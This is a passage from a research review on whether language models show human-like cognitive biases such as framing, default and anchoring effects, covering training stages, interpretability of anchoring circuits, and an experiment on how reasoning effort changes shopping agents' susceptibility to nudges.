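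Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the same gambles in mathematical notation. In 396 of 400 runs, the models answered that the options were equally good, whether or not the starting position was a loss. When the prompt required a single choice, they always chose the certain option. Payne concludes that the framing effect depends entirely on the language.

The mathematical prompt did more than remove the words, however. It also included this rule and goal, where Δ is the change in points:

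V(Δ) = Δ

Choose the action with the highest expected V(Δ)

The rule makes every extra point equally valuable, which leaves no reason to seek or avoid risk. All three options have an expected value of 0.5, so the only correct answer is a tie. The worded scenarios did not specify an attitude to risk. A fairer test would add the same rule to them or remove it from the mathematical ones.

Payne reports that o3 usually worked out the averages in the military scenarios, yet it still took somewhat more risks in the loss versions. Since the averages were equal, they gave o3 no reason to prefer one option, and the wording could still influence its choice. The experiment supports a link between bias and wording, but it tested only fully trained models, so it cannot show when in training they learned that link.

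### The effect of preference training

The dataset swap tested instruction data, not preference ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that models may learn framing effects from the people who rate their answers. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the ratings are unstable, but not that models learn framing effects from them.

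OLMo 3, a newer open family, lets researchers test each stage because its developers released the intermediate versions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a different kind of bias, the habit of giving the same answer to requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They called a bias deep if the answer also survived when they put the question in everyday scenarios, and shallow if it did not. The percentages are shares of 4,442 prompts:

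| OLMo-3-7B version | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Deep biases were mostly present from the start, and later training mainly added answers that depend on a particular wording. Framing effects also depend on wording, so later training may matter more for them than for a preference such as a favourite butterfly. Nobody has yet shown this for OLMo 3.

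Preference training can also create a bias that earlier stages do not produce. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct held steady through instruction tuning, then rose sharply when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat answers. A reasoning model from the same family went through the same stages without developing the bias. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, so the content of the data probably mattered more than the training method. The bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in the chat version of Llama 3.1, but not in the base model, could have a similar origin.

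But preference data do not erase the base model's influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which developers train on ratings to score other models' answers. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and one built on Gemma to variants of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the base models. This difference concerns values rather than framing or defaults, but Itzhak's team found the same kind of persistence.

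Later training does not always make choices more human. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions as predictors of human decisions. Base models predicted better by nearly ten to one in games with repeated rounds, such as bargaining, while tuned models did better on lotteries and one-shot games. The researchers think tuning pushes models towards textbook-rational answers, which describe behaviour fairly well in simple choices but poorly once people start to retaliate or return favours. In Ge's study, mathematical training similarly moved choices on gambles closer to the highest expected payoff.

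### From small open models to the frontier

The base model's influence on bias appears in several open model families, so it probably persists in the largest models. How much of it remains is unknown, because frontier developers do not publish their training data and usually do not publish their base models. They also train their models far more after the base stage than Itzhak's team did, so the scores for particular biases may not carry over.

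In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven newer models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3, on scenarios from the benchmark Itzhak's team used. The average anchoring score was 0.16, in the human direction, but the average framing score was −0.34, in the opposite direction, and all seven models scored negative. The framing scores for OLMo and T5 had nearly all been positive. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutral. However, the study used only five scenarios per bias and a different scoring formula, which could also explain the difference.

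A decisive experiment would change the pretraining text while keeping the architecture and size fixed. One corpus could be ordinary text, and the other the same text with descriptions of bias experiments and examples of biased choices filtered out. Researchers could train two base models on each corpus, with different seeds, and then tune each of the four with every pairing of two instruction datasets and two sets of preference ratings. That would give 16 combinations, or 48 final models if each combination were tuned with three seeds. One set of ratings could come only from people who give similar ratings to differently worded versions of the same answer. If framing effects come from raters, models trained on that set should show smaller framing effects.

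The format of the questions would need as much care as the training. Chat models are trained to use a template that separates the user's words from the model's. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their moral judgments, found that without the template, and with nothing at stake, an instruction-tuned model looked more cautious when acting than when judging, by 0.038. With the template, it looked less cautious when acting, by 0.055. Researchers who compared the first result with that of a base model, which has no template, would have wrongly attributed the apparent caution to tuning. They could avoid this mistake by testing tuned models with and without the template and giving base models unrelated examples to show how to answer. They would also need to check that each model answers the neutral questions consistently, so that random answers are not mistaken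 for a lack of bias.

Training base models at frontier scale for this purpose would be extremely expensive. A frontier developer could run a cheaper experiment by saving a copy of its model after each training stage and giving every copy the same tests, including a checkout page with a ticked box. This would show at what stage the model began to leave the box ticked, though not which texts or ratings were responsible.

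## Are the mechanisms comparable to those in people?

Only some of the human mechanisms could also operate in models. The most likely are those in which a default or a choice of words provides information. Others depend on effort being tiring, on anticipated regret or on a small working memory, none of which is known to exist in models. Researchers have found pathways inside models that carry an anchor's influence, but this does not show that models anchor for the same reasons as people.

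### Defaults: effort, advice or loss?

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) compared effort, advice and a feeling of loss as reasons people keep defaults. Effort includes working out what they want, and the feeling of loss comes from treating the default as something they already own.

Defaults often imply a recommendation. In experiments for *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein asked people to act as policymakers. Those willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make "donor" the default. Participants also inferred that policymakers who chose this default thought people ought to be donors.

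Dinner's team found more support for the ownership explanation. In their first experiment, 190 people imagined that a contractor had fitted one kind of light bulb in their home and would swap it for another at no cost. When old-style incandescent bulbs were already fitted, 43.8% of participants chose them, compared with 20.2% when the efficient bulbs were fitted. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing, and thoughts in favour of the fitted bulb came earlier and in greater numbers. This difference in thoughts statistically accounted for the default effect. Participants' ratings of effort, and of what the contractor seemed to want, did not predict who kept the default. But they gave these ratings after choosing, and people do not always know why they chose something.

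The researchers explain the result with query theory, which holds that people search memory for arguments one side at a time and the first search makes the second less productive. A language model could show something similar, because each argument it writes affects what it writes next. One could test this by making a model list the arguments against the default first, as Dinner's team did with people in a later experiment.

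Effort is not needed to explain why models follow defaults. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models two games in which the answer was a number from 0 to 30. Keeping the pre-filled number took no less work than changing it, because the model had to write a number either way. In one game, four players took tokens from a shared pool. In the other, they contributed tokens towards a common target. The researchers measured how much the default added to the probability of its own value:

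Pull = P(number | pre-filled) − P(number | no default)

They stated the number and then added one of four sentences, paraphrased here:

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Average pull, taking game | Average pull, contributing game |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| It has been pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| It is shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
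| The system suggests it, but choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

If models followed defaults because they took them as advice, the explicit suggestion should have had the strongest effect, but it only tied for first in one game and came third in the other. Repeating the number doesn't fully explain the results either, because the last three sentences all repeat it, yet the third had the weakest effect.

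Models also differed greatly. When the default was to take 26 tokens, which no standard strategy for the game recommends, GPT-5.1 gave that number a probability of at least 92% under all four wordings, while Llama 3.3 70B never gave it more than 1%. Montero-Porras and colleagues mention anchoring, instruction following and patterns in training data as possible causes.

The evidence for loss aversion in models is weak. Kraishan found loss aversion scores in the opposite direction to people's in all seven models, though five scenarios were too few to establish a reversal. Bose tested the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The effect is about 35 percentage points in people, but it never exceeded 2 points in gpt-oss-120B. Bose suggests that pride and anticipated regret may have no counterpart in this kind of test, but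 notes that behaviour alone cannot prove this. The prompts also stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the sensible answer easy to find.

### Framing: a reference point or a hint?

Prospect theory explains framing with a value function, which converts a gain or loss x, measured from a reference point, into how good or bad it seems:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

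In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and β at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. Exponents below 1 give shrinking sensitivity to further gains or losses, and a λ above 1 gives loss aversion. These are the values for the 600-lives problem, leaving out the theory's adjustment of probabilities:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 |

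Which programme scores better depends on the wording, as in the earlier square-root example. Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because λ multiplies the scores of both options in the second row. Finding the human pattern in a model therefore does not show that the model is loss averse.

Another explanation is that wording reveals something about the speaker's situation. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef described as "75% lean" or "25% fat". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but the first may suggest that most ground beef is less lean, and the second that most is less fatty. A listener who draws these inferences has a reason to prefer the "lean" beef.

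Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent", which means that the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Suppose that half of coffee machines are more reliable than their rivals. Sellers of these machines write "95% trouble-free" 80% of the time and "5% faulty" otherwise, while sellers of the rest use each description half the time. The chance that a machine is one of the more reliable ones is then:

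After "95% trouble-free": 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

After "5% faulty": 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

An agent that prefers the "trouble-free" machine is using the wording sensibly. If both groups of sellers chose their words in the same way, both chances would be 50% and the wording would not justify the preference.

Models' risk ratings are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all seven models rated the same probability as riskier, on average, when the prompt stated it as a chance of failure. The models may have inferred that the user was worried, or words for failure may be associated with higher risk ratings. Telling a model that a coin flip chose the wording would help separate these explanations.

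Some human-like patterns in models probably come from role-playing. When Bose named the framing effect, gpt-oss-120B showed a 62-point framing gap. After Bose added one sentence describing the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the gap became 32 points in the opposite direction. Bose also adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The same model never went along with the group when the prompt presented a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line and then chose the group's. People in Asch's experiment also conformed, but without being told what it was about.

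### Anchoring: adjustment or retrieval?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler offered an alternative called selective accessibility. When people consider whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, they look for reasons it might. Those reasons then come to mind more easily when people estimate the number.

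Huang and colleagues, in their review of the human evidence, favour selective retrieval as the explanation for anchoring, partly because warnings and rewards for accuracy do not reliably reduce it. Insufficient adjustment still seems to explain some cases in which people supply the starting number themselves. For example, many Americans asked when George Washington became president start from 1776 and move forward.

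Researchers can measure traces of retrieval in people. In a 2000 study, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average German car cost more or less than a given price, which was either high or low. After the high price, people were quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars, such as "Mercedes". An equivalent test for a model would measure whether a high anchor for the number of fjords in Norway raises the probability the model assigns to other statements that suggest a large number, such as one about the country's long and jagged coast.

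### Scarcity and urgency: value, regret or too little time?

People may infer that a scarce product is good because others have bought it. In the 1975 cookie experiment, people found cookies more desirable when demand had made them scarce than when an accident had. People may also expect to regret missing out. A deadline can leave too little time to think, but this cannot explain the 2018 experiments, in which people had ample time for either task. A deadline may also distract people from what each option is worth.

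Only the first explanation applies easily to models, and the evidence for it is poor because a neutral sentence sometimes helped a product as much as a stock warning did. A countdown does not reduce the computation available to a model unless the software cuts the model off or the model responds by reasoning less.

*Under Pressure* (2026) looked for an internal counterpart to pressure in two small Qwen models, the larger with 2 billion parameters. The researchers added or subtracted a "pressure" pattern in a model's internal state and measured how likely the model was to choose a shortcut. This part of the study, which they call a pilot, used only four prompts. A strong effect would show that the pattern influences choices, but not that the model feels hurried.

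The explanations differ in what they require of the chooser:

| Explanation in people | What it requires | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the default saves effort | Effort that the chooser wants to avoid | Models follow defaults even when changing them takes no extra work |
| The default is advice | An inference about whoever set it | Mixed, as calling it a suggestion does not always strengthen its pull |
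| Giving up the default is a loss | Losses that weigh more than gains | Weak, and sometimes in the opposite direction |
| Outcomes count from a reference point | Shrinking sensitivity to further gains or losses | Some models show the choice pattern, but its cause is unknown |
| Wording contains a hint | An inference about the speaker | Risk ratings are consistent with it |
| Adjustment stops too soon | A search that starts from the anchor | Not established |
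| The anchor affects retrieval | Easier access to facts that fit the anchor | Not directly tested |
| Scarcity signals value | An inference about demand or quality | Little, as neutral text can have a similar effect |
| People expect to regret missing out | An anticipated feeling | None known |
| A deadline leaves no time to think | Limited time | Possible only if reasoning is cut short |

### Tracing an anchor through a model

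A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention updates each token's activations using information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks transform each token's activations separately. Researchers can change these activations and see how the model's answer changes.

Huang and colleagues did this with activation patching, using Llama 3.1 8B and ten questions on which it had already shown anchoring. The method has three steps:

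1. In the clean run, the model reads the whole question, including the anchor, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to selected tokens, such as the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activation for one token at one layer.

If the model's answer moves back towards the clean one, that token mattered at that layer. The researchers measured the recovery like this:

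Recovery = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the early layers, and usually no more than the subject of the question did. The model's own first answer ("higher" or "lower") had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and has little effect on later processing.

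However, the method could have missed later effects. The researchers tracked selected tokens and averaged the rest, probably including the position from which the model predicts its answer. If attention had already moved information about the anchor to that position by the middle layers, restoring the anchor token in later layers would have little effect, even if the information still affected the answer. The noise also removes the number altogether, so a recovery shows that the answer depends on the number, but not that the number pulls the answer towards itself.

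### From tokens to pathways

In June 2026, Hillary Owusu, Sarah Wiegreffe and Naomi Feldman used a measure aimed at this pull in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They gave four models 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. For one question, the right answer was 27 days, and the prompt first said that a slot machine had stopped on 15 or 49. A control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens.

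A model gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers compared two of them:

m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the answer matching the anchor

The ratio between the two probabilities is e^m, so m is 0 when the answers are equally likely. If the anchor lowers m from 2 to 1, the correct answer goes from being 7.4 times as likely as the anchor to 2.7 times. The table shows the average change in m and the average shift in the model's estimate, as a percentage of the range of possible answers:

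| Model | Change in m, low / high anchor | Shift in estimate, low / high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −1.28 / −2.29 | −11.2% / +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 / −7.10 | −14.1% / +20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 / −0.31 | −3.5% / +4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 / −1.41 | −6.3% / +2.3% |

Anchors lowered the logit difference, m, in every case, and more so after instruction tuning. But high anchors shifted the tuned Llama's estimates less than the base model's. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.18 for high anchors in the tuned Llama, compared with 0.75 in the base model. The logit difference is therefore a poor guide to how high anchors affect the tuned Llama.

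Next, the team looked for a circuit, a part of the model that is enough to reproduce the effect:

1. They treated the model as a network, with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as components and the routes between them as connections.
2. They scored each connection by how much its signal changed when the anchor was present and how sensitive m was to that signal.
3. They kept the connections with the highest scores as the circuit.
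4. They ran the control prompt, but replaced all signals outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt.

If the circuit carries the effect, protecting it from the anchor should keep m close to its control value. The team called this faithfulness:

Faithfulness = (m with the circuit protected − m with the anchor) / (m in the control − m with the anchor)

If m is 3 in the control, 1 with the anchor and 2.8 with the circuit protected, faithfulness is (2.8 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.9.

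Averaged over circuits of all sizes, the best method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Random sets of connections scored 0.25 to 0.33. This suggests that anchoring depends more on the connections between components than on a few "biased" components. But the averages include very large circuits, so results for the top 5% of connections are more informative. Those connections recovered 92% of the low-anchor effect in base Qwen but only 41% in tuned Llama.

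Circuits for low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their connections, and each worked nearly as well for the other kind of anchor when averaged over all sizes. The important connections were in the early layers of Llama, as in Huang's study, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen.

Instruction tuning left the circuits in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. Base and tuned versions shared about 65% of their top connections. But when the team chose the top 5% of connections using tuned Qwen and tested them in base Qwen, the share of the low-anchor effect they recovered fell from 92% to 29%. Larger circuits transferred much better. A developer who weakened anchoring by editing a few connections in a base model would therefore have to recheck the edit after tuning.

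Less is known about where framing acts. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that changes in choice caused by framing emerge in late layers. It used a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to earlier activations to see which words they would make most likely. This method best detects information that is already close to becoming an answer, so the difference in methods may partly explain why framing effects appeared in later layers than anchoring effects did in Llama.

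Locating a pathway does not show what it does. The anchoring circuits were found using only irrelevant numbers, and the same connections might carry any number in a prompt, including a useful one. Repeating the analysis with numbers from a reliable source would show whether the model handles the two differently. We also can't tell from a circuit whether anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment or selective retrieval, since both theories allow information to travel from the anchor to the answer. No one has mapped a comparable pathway in people, so we can't compare the circuits directly with human ones.

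### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Some researchers see a deeper likeness in the order of processing. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that anchoring and a preference for early information are mathematically unavoidable in models that process text from left to right. In such models, a "causal mask" lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so earlier tokens can influence more of the text than later ones. The paper compares this with human working memory, which also takes in information in sequence.

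Wu and colleagues first add up the attention that each position receives. If every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first of four tokens receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 units per layer and the last receives 0.25. But a later position can receive more than an earlier one, even with a causal mask and some attention between different tokens, although Wu and colleagues claim that these two assumptions rule this out. Suppose the second of three tokens gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, and the third gives 80% to the second and 10% each to the first and itself. The second token then receives 1.7 units and the first only 1.2.

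The evidence that language models tend to favour early positions is stronger than the evidence that they must. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masks bias deep networks towards early positions, but that common ways of encoding distance between tokens partly offset this. Shopping agents also prefer different rows and columns, which suggests that models do not simply favour whatever comes first.

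The theorem on early information shows only that some change in the order of the input alters some probability, by an unspecified amount. It also assumes that a model's output depends on position, which is almost the same as the theorem's conclusion.

The anchoring theorem starts from the fact that attention can carry information about the anchor to where the model produces its answer. But later layers can discard that information or use it to identify the number as irrelevant. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B processed an anchor before answering, but its median anchoring index was 0.

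Wu and colleagues estimate that a typical model's answer contains at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor, enough to distinguish about 25 equally likely numbers. That is impossible in the usual experiment, which has only two equally likely anchors. An answer that perfectly reveals which anchor the model saw would contain only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

The third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order. Eight products can appear in 40,320 orders, so doing this exactly is impractical. But Wu and colleagues' formula implies that averaging over 100 random orders would reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points or less. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) avoids averaging by changing how attention works between documents so that their order no longer matters. Neither approach would remove anchoring,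 because the irrelevant number would still be in the prompt.

The twelve models tested are also dated. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, and none is a recent reasoning model. Anchoring was common in those models, with published rates from 38% to 51%, but it may be avoidable.

In an experiment with 289 people, anchors had more influence when they came before background information than after it, which fits the general idea. Wu and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their reported means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, which is above that range. The prediction also depends mostly on a scaling constant taken from earlier studies of people. Without that constant, the formula gives only 0.05.

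Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance is loose. Human working memory holds about four items, while a model can draw on its whole context window. In their second human study, having to remember a longer number increased the advantage of early anchors, and this advantage was smaller in people with greater memory capacity. That part of the human effect seems to depend on a memory limit that models do not share.

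### Separating inference from bias

Following a default or frame can be sensible, just as following an old price or a true stock warning can be. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher point out in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that other people usually choose the defaults and wordings we meet, and that their choices tend to convey relevant information. A new employee who knows nothing about pensions may do well to accept the employer's default plan. An agent that accepts a default when it knows equally little could be just as rational.

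This objection is strongest when the person who set the default knows more than the chooser and wants the chooser to do well. It is weaker for the protection plan in the coffee machine example, because the shop profits from the ticked box. It also cannot justify following a number that the prompt describes as random, as Qwen3-8B did in Jhang's anchoring experiment.

A similar test for defaults would tell the agent how the shop set them. Some agents would see no explanation, some would read that the shop ticks boxes at random, and some that it ticks the option most past buyers were happy with. These invented results show how to read the test:

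| Explanation on the page | Plan chosen, box unticked | Plan chosen, box ticked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Boxes are ticked at random | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Ticks show what satisfied past buyers | 40% | 95% | 55 points |

Here, telling the agent that the tick was random removes 30 of the 40 points, which suggests that most of the effect came from treating the tick as information. The remaining 10 points need another cause, such as inertia, loss aversion or a habit of leaving forms unchanged. If all 40 points had remained, the agent probably wasn't treating the tick as information, provided that it understood the explanation.

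Each explanation should appear on both the ticked and unticked pages, since mentioning the plan could itself affect sales. The experimenter should ask the agent in separate runs how the boxes were set, to check that it understood. The page should avoid the language of psychology experiments, because naming an effect can lead the agent to show it.

Montero-Porras and colleagues came close to this test by changing how the prompt described the default, but they never told the models that it was random. If people and a model saw the same pages, and being told that the default was random reduced people's shift from 40 points to 10 but left the model's at 40, people and the model would have followed the same default for different reasons.

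## Does more reasoning reduce an agent's susceptibility?

More reasoning usually makes a model less likely to keep a default. But it can make the model more susceptible to cues that look like evidence, such as a label about customer satisfaction, and it has little consistent effect on several biases in text-only tests.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists divide human thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that first comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Working through the problem gives the right answer, 5 cents.

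In 2013, Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen applied this division to nudges. A default works without reflection, so they would class it as a Type 1 nudge. Information about what other people do is a Type 2 nudge, because it works only if someone thinks about it. Deliberation should therefore weaken defaults and may strengthen cues about other people's choices.

A reasoning model's intermediate text somewhat resembles System 2 thinking, and developers have drawn on this similarity. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Augment AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) counts dozens of studies at the AI frontier that use two-system theories to improve models.

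Halimeh and colleagues use the analogy only to describe behaviour, for two reasons. They cite a 2025 review in Nature Reviews Psychology by Brady, Nulty and colleagues for the view that models produce behaviour from learned statistical patterns and do not reason as people do, even when their choices look human. People also switch between fast and slow thinking as a situation demands, whereas training and a setting largely determine how much a model reasons.

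### The grocery experiment

The team tested the prediction in September 2026. Each agent had to buy missing ingredients for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The shop showed a picture and a short description of each product, and the agent could revise its choices on a summary page before confirming them.

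A third of the agents saw a neutral shop. Another third found one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product in each category labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of each group ran with reasoning switched off and half with high reasoning effort. Together, the 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices. These are the estimated shares choosing the target product:

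| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning | Odds ratio, high against off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 50% | 48% | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.12) |
| Default | 92% | 86% | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62) |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% | 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20) |

Both changes went in the predicted direction but were small compared with the effects of the cues. Averaged over the two reasoning settings, the default multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 8.7, and the label multiplied them by 37. From the expected baseline of 50%, the default shifted choices by 42 percentage points without reasoning and 36 with it. The label shifted them by 46 points without reasoning and 48 with it.

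Halimeh and colleagues describe these results as susceptibility falling by about half for defaults and rising by about 70% for the label. Those figures are changes in odds. The extra reasoning moved only about 6 choices in 100 away from the default and 1 or 2 in 100 towards the label. The percentages are estimates for a typical agent, and the raw shares for the default were probably a few points lower.

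### One model accounts for most of the change

The averages hide large differences between the six models:

| Model | Default, off → high | Satisfaction label, off → high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
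| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → nearly 100% |

The Gemini figures for the label are calculated from the published coefficients. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total fall in default choices. It kept the default 48% of the time, but it may not have picked at random. The experiment preselected each product for half of the agents, so a model that always bought its own favourite would also keep the default half the time.

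Reasoning could make a model keep the default less often by weakening the default's effect, or by giving the model firmer preferences that sometimes override it. Suppose preselecting one of two products multiplies the odds of choosing it by 12. A model with no preference then keeps the default 92% of the time. If reasoning leads the model to prefer one product by 4 to 1, it keeps the default 98% of the time when that product is preselected (48 to 1) and 75% of the time when the other is (3 to 1). If each product is preselected equally often, the average is 86%, even though preselection still multiplies the odds by 12.

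Separate figures for each product would show which of these happened. Firmer preferences alone would also have lowered the label's share, so they cannot explain why GPT-5.4-mini followed it more often.

Halimeh's team also compared the larger model from each company with the smaller one. With high reasoning, the odds of keeping the default fell by 61% in the larger models and 23% in the smaller ones. The odds of following the label roughly doubled in the smaller models but did not clearly change in the larger ones. Overall, the default multiplied the odds by 4.6 in the larger models and 15.9 in the smaller ones, while the label multiplied them by 108 in the larger models and 18 in the smaller ones.

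With reasoning off, the smaller model from each of the three companies kept the default more often than the larger one, and the larger model followed the label more often. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and three models of each size are too few to establish a general pattern. Without reasoning, the larger models also followed the label at least 98% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time, so reasoning could hardly raise their rate.

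### Was following the label a mistake?

The designers of the original shop chose pairs of products that people liked about equally. This suits an experiment on nudges, but it gives an agent little reason besides the nudge to prefer either product. In Cherep's shopping experiments, messages likewise had much more influence when ratings and prices were equal.

A satisfaction label is also evidence of quality. If two packets of coffee look equally good and customers are happier with one, a sensible shopper should choose that one every time. By that standard, the extra reasoning made the agents slightly better shoppers, raising the figure from 96% to 98%. A preselected box with no explanation is weaker evidence, so relying on it less could be an improvement too.

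The results therefore fit two accounts. In the two-systems account, reasoning reduces the influence of automatic cues and increases that of reflective ones. In the other, reasoning brings the weight a model gives each cue closer to the cue's value as evidence. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because its automatic cue was uninformative and its reflective cue was informative.

Reversing that pairing would help distinguish the two explanations. One version of the shop could preselect the product that past buyers were happiest with and explain this once, before the agent starts shopping. Another could keep the satisfaction label but state that it rests on a single review. If reasoning helps a model weigh evidence, more of it should make the agent follow the informative default more often and the poorly supported label less often, whereas the two-systems account predicts the opposite.

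An experimenter could also put the label on an option that conflicts with the user's request. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest coffee, and the labelled packet costs £2 more. Choosing the labelled packet would be an error, and the experiment would show whether high reasoning made that error more common.

### People in the same shop

The agents' shop was a close copy of one built for people. Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, in *Who can be nudged?*, ran two experiments with 519 and 1,042 people in Germany, who imagined buying the same six ingredients. The social cue was a label for the highest customer recommendation rate, and some participants saw it on a product that was also preselected. These shares are calculated from the published coefficients:

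| | Default | Label | Both on the same product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first experiment | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| People, second experiment | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Agents, reasoning off | 92% | 96% | Not tested |
| Agents, high reasoning | 86% | 98% | Not tested |

Against a 50% baseline, a single cue shifted people by 8 to 12 points and agents by 36 to 48. This comparison is better matched than most between people and models, because the products were the same and the tasks nearly the same. The studies still differed in language and in the wording of the label. People also have tastes in bread and coffee that may limit how far any cue can move them.

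Ingendahl and colleagues expected defaults to work less well on people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait had about 17% lower odds of keeping the default. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the larger second experiment did not reproduce it.

The second experiment was also designed to make people think harder. Half of the participants read that they would have to explain their choices in writing and that experts would rate their arguments. They spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, against 148 for the others, and wrote explanations about twice as long. But they remembered the options no better, and neither cue's effect was clearly stronger or weaker. For the default, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, which rules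 out a halving like the one seen in the agents.

This is some evidence against the two-systems explanation of defaults in people, but deliberation may still matter, since an extra 33 seconds in an imaginary shop is a weak manipulation. Switching a model from no reasoning text to high effort is a much bigger change, so the human and agent experiments do not show how people and agents would compare if they deliberated equally hard.

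### What does "reasoning off" switch off?

To check that the reasoning setting worked, Halimeh's team asked the six models to count letters, including the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy". Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning. GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it.

Both Claude models, however, scored 100% with reasoning on or off. With it off, Sonnet still spelled out the word in its visible answer in 87% of cases and Haiku in every case, compared with 5% for GPT-5.4. Turning reasoning off disables a separate stage of reasoning, but the model can still reason in its reply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which tests six models with thinking controls, also reports that models keep thinking when told not to.

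Halimeh and colleagues suggest this may explain why reasoning made so little difference to the Claude agents in the shop. It does not explain the other models' results well. GPT-5.4-mini gained 63 percentage points on letter counting but kept the default about as often as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only 1 point, because it was already almost perfect, yet its use of the default fell the most.

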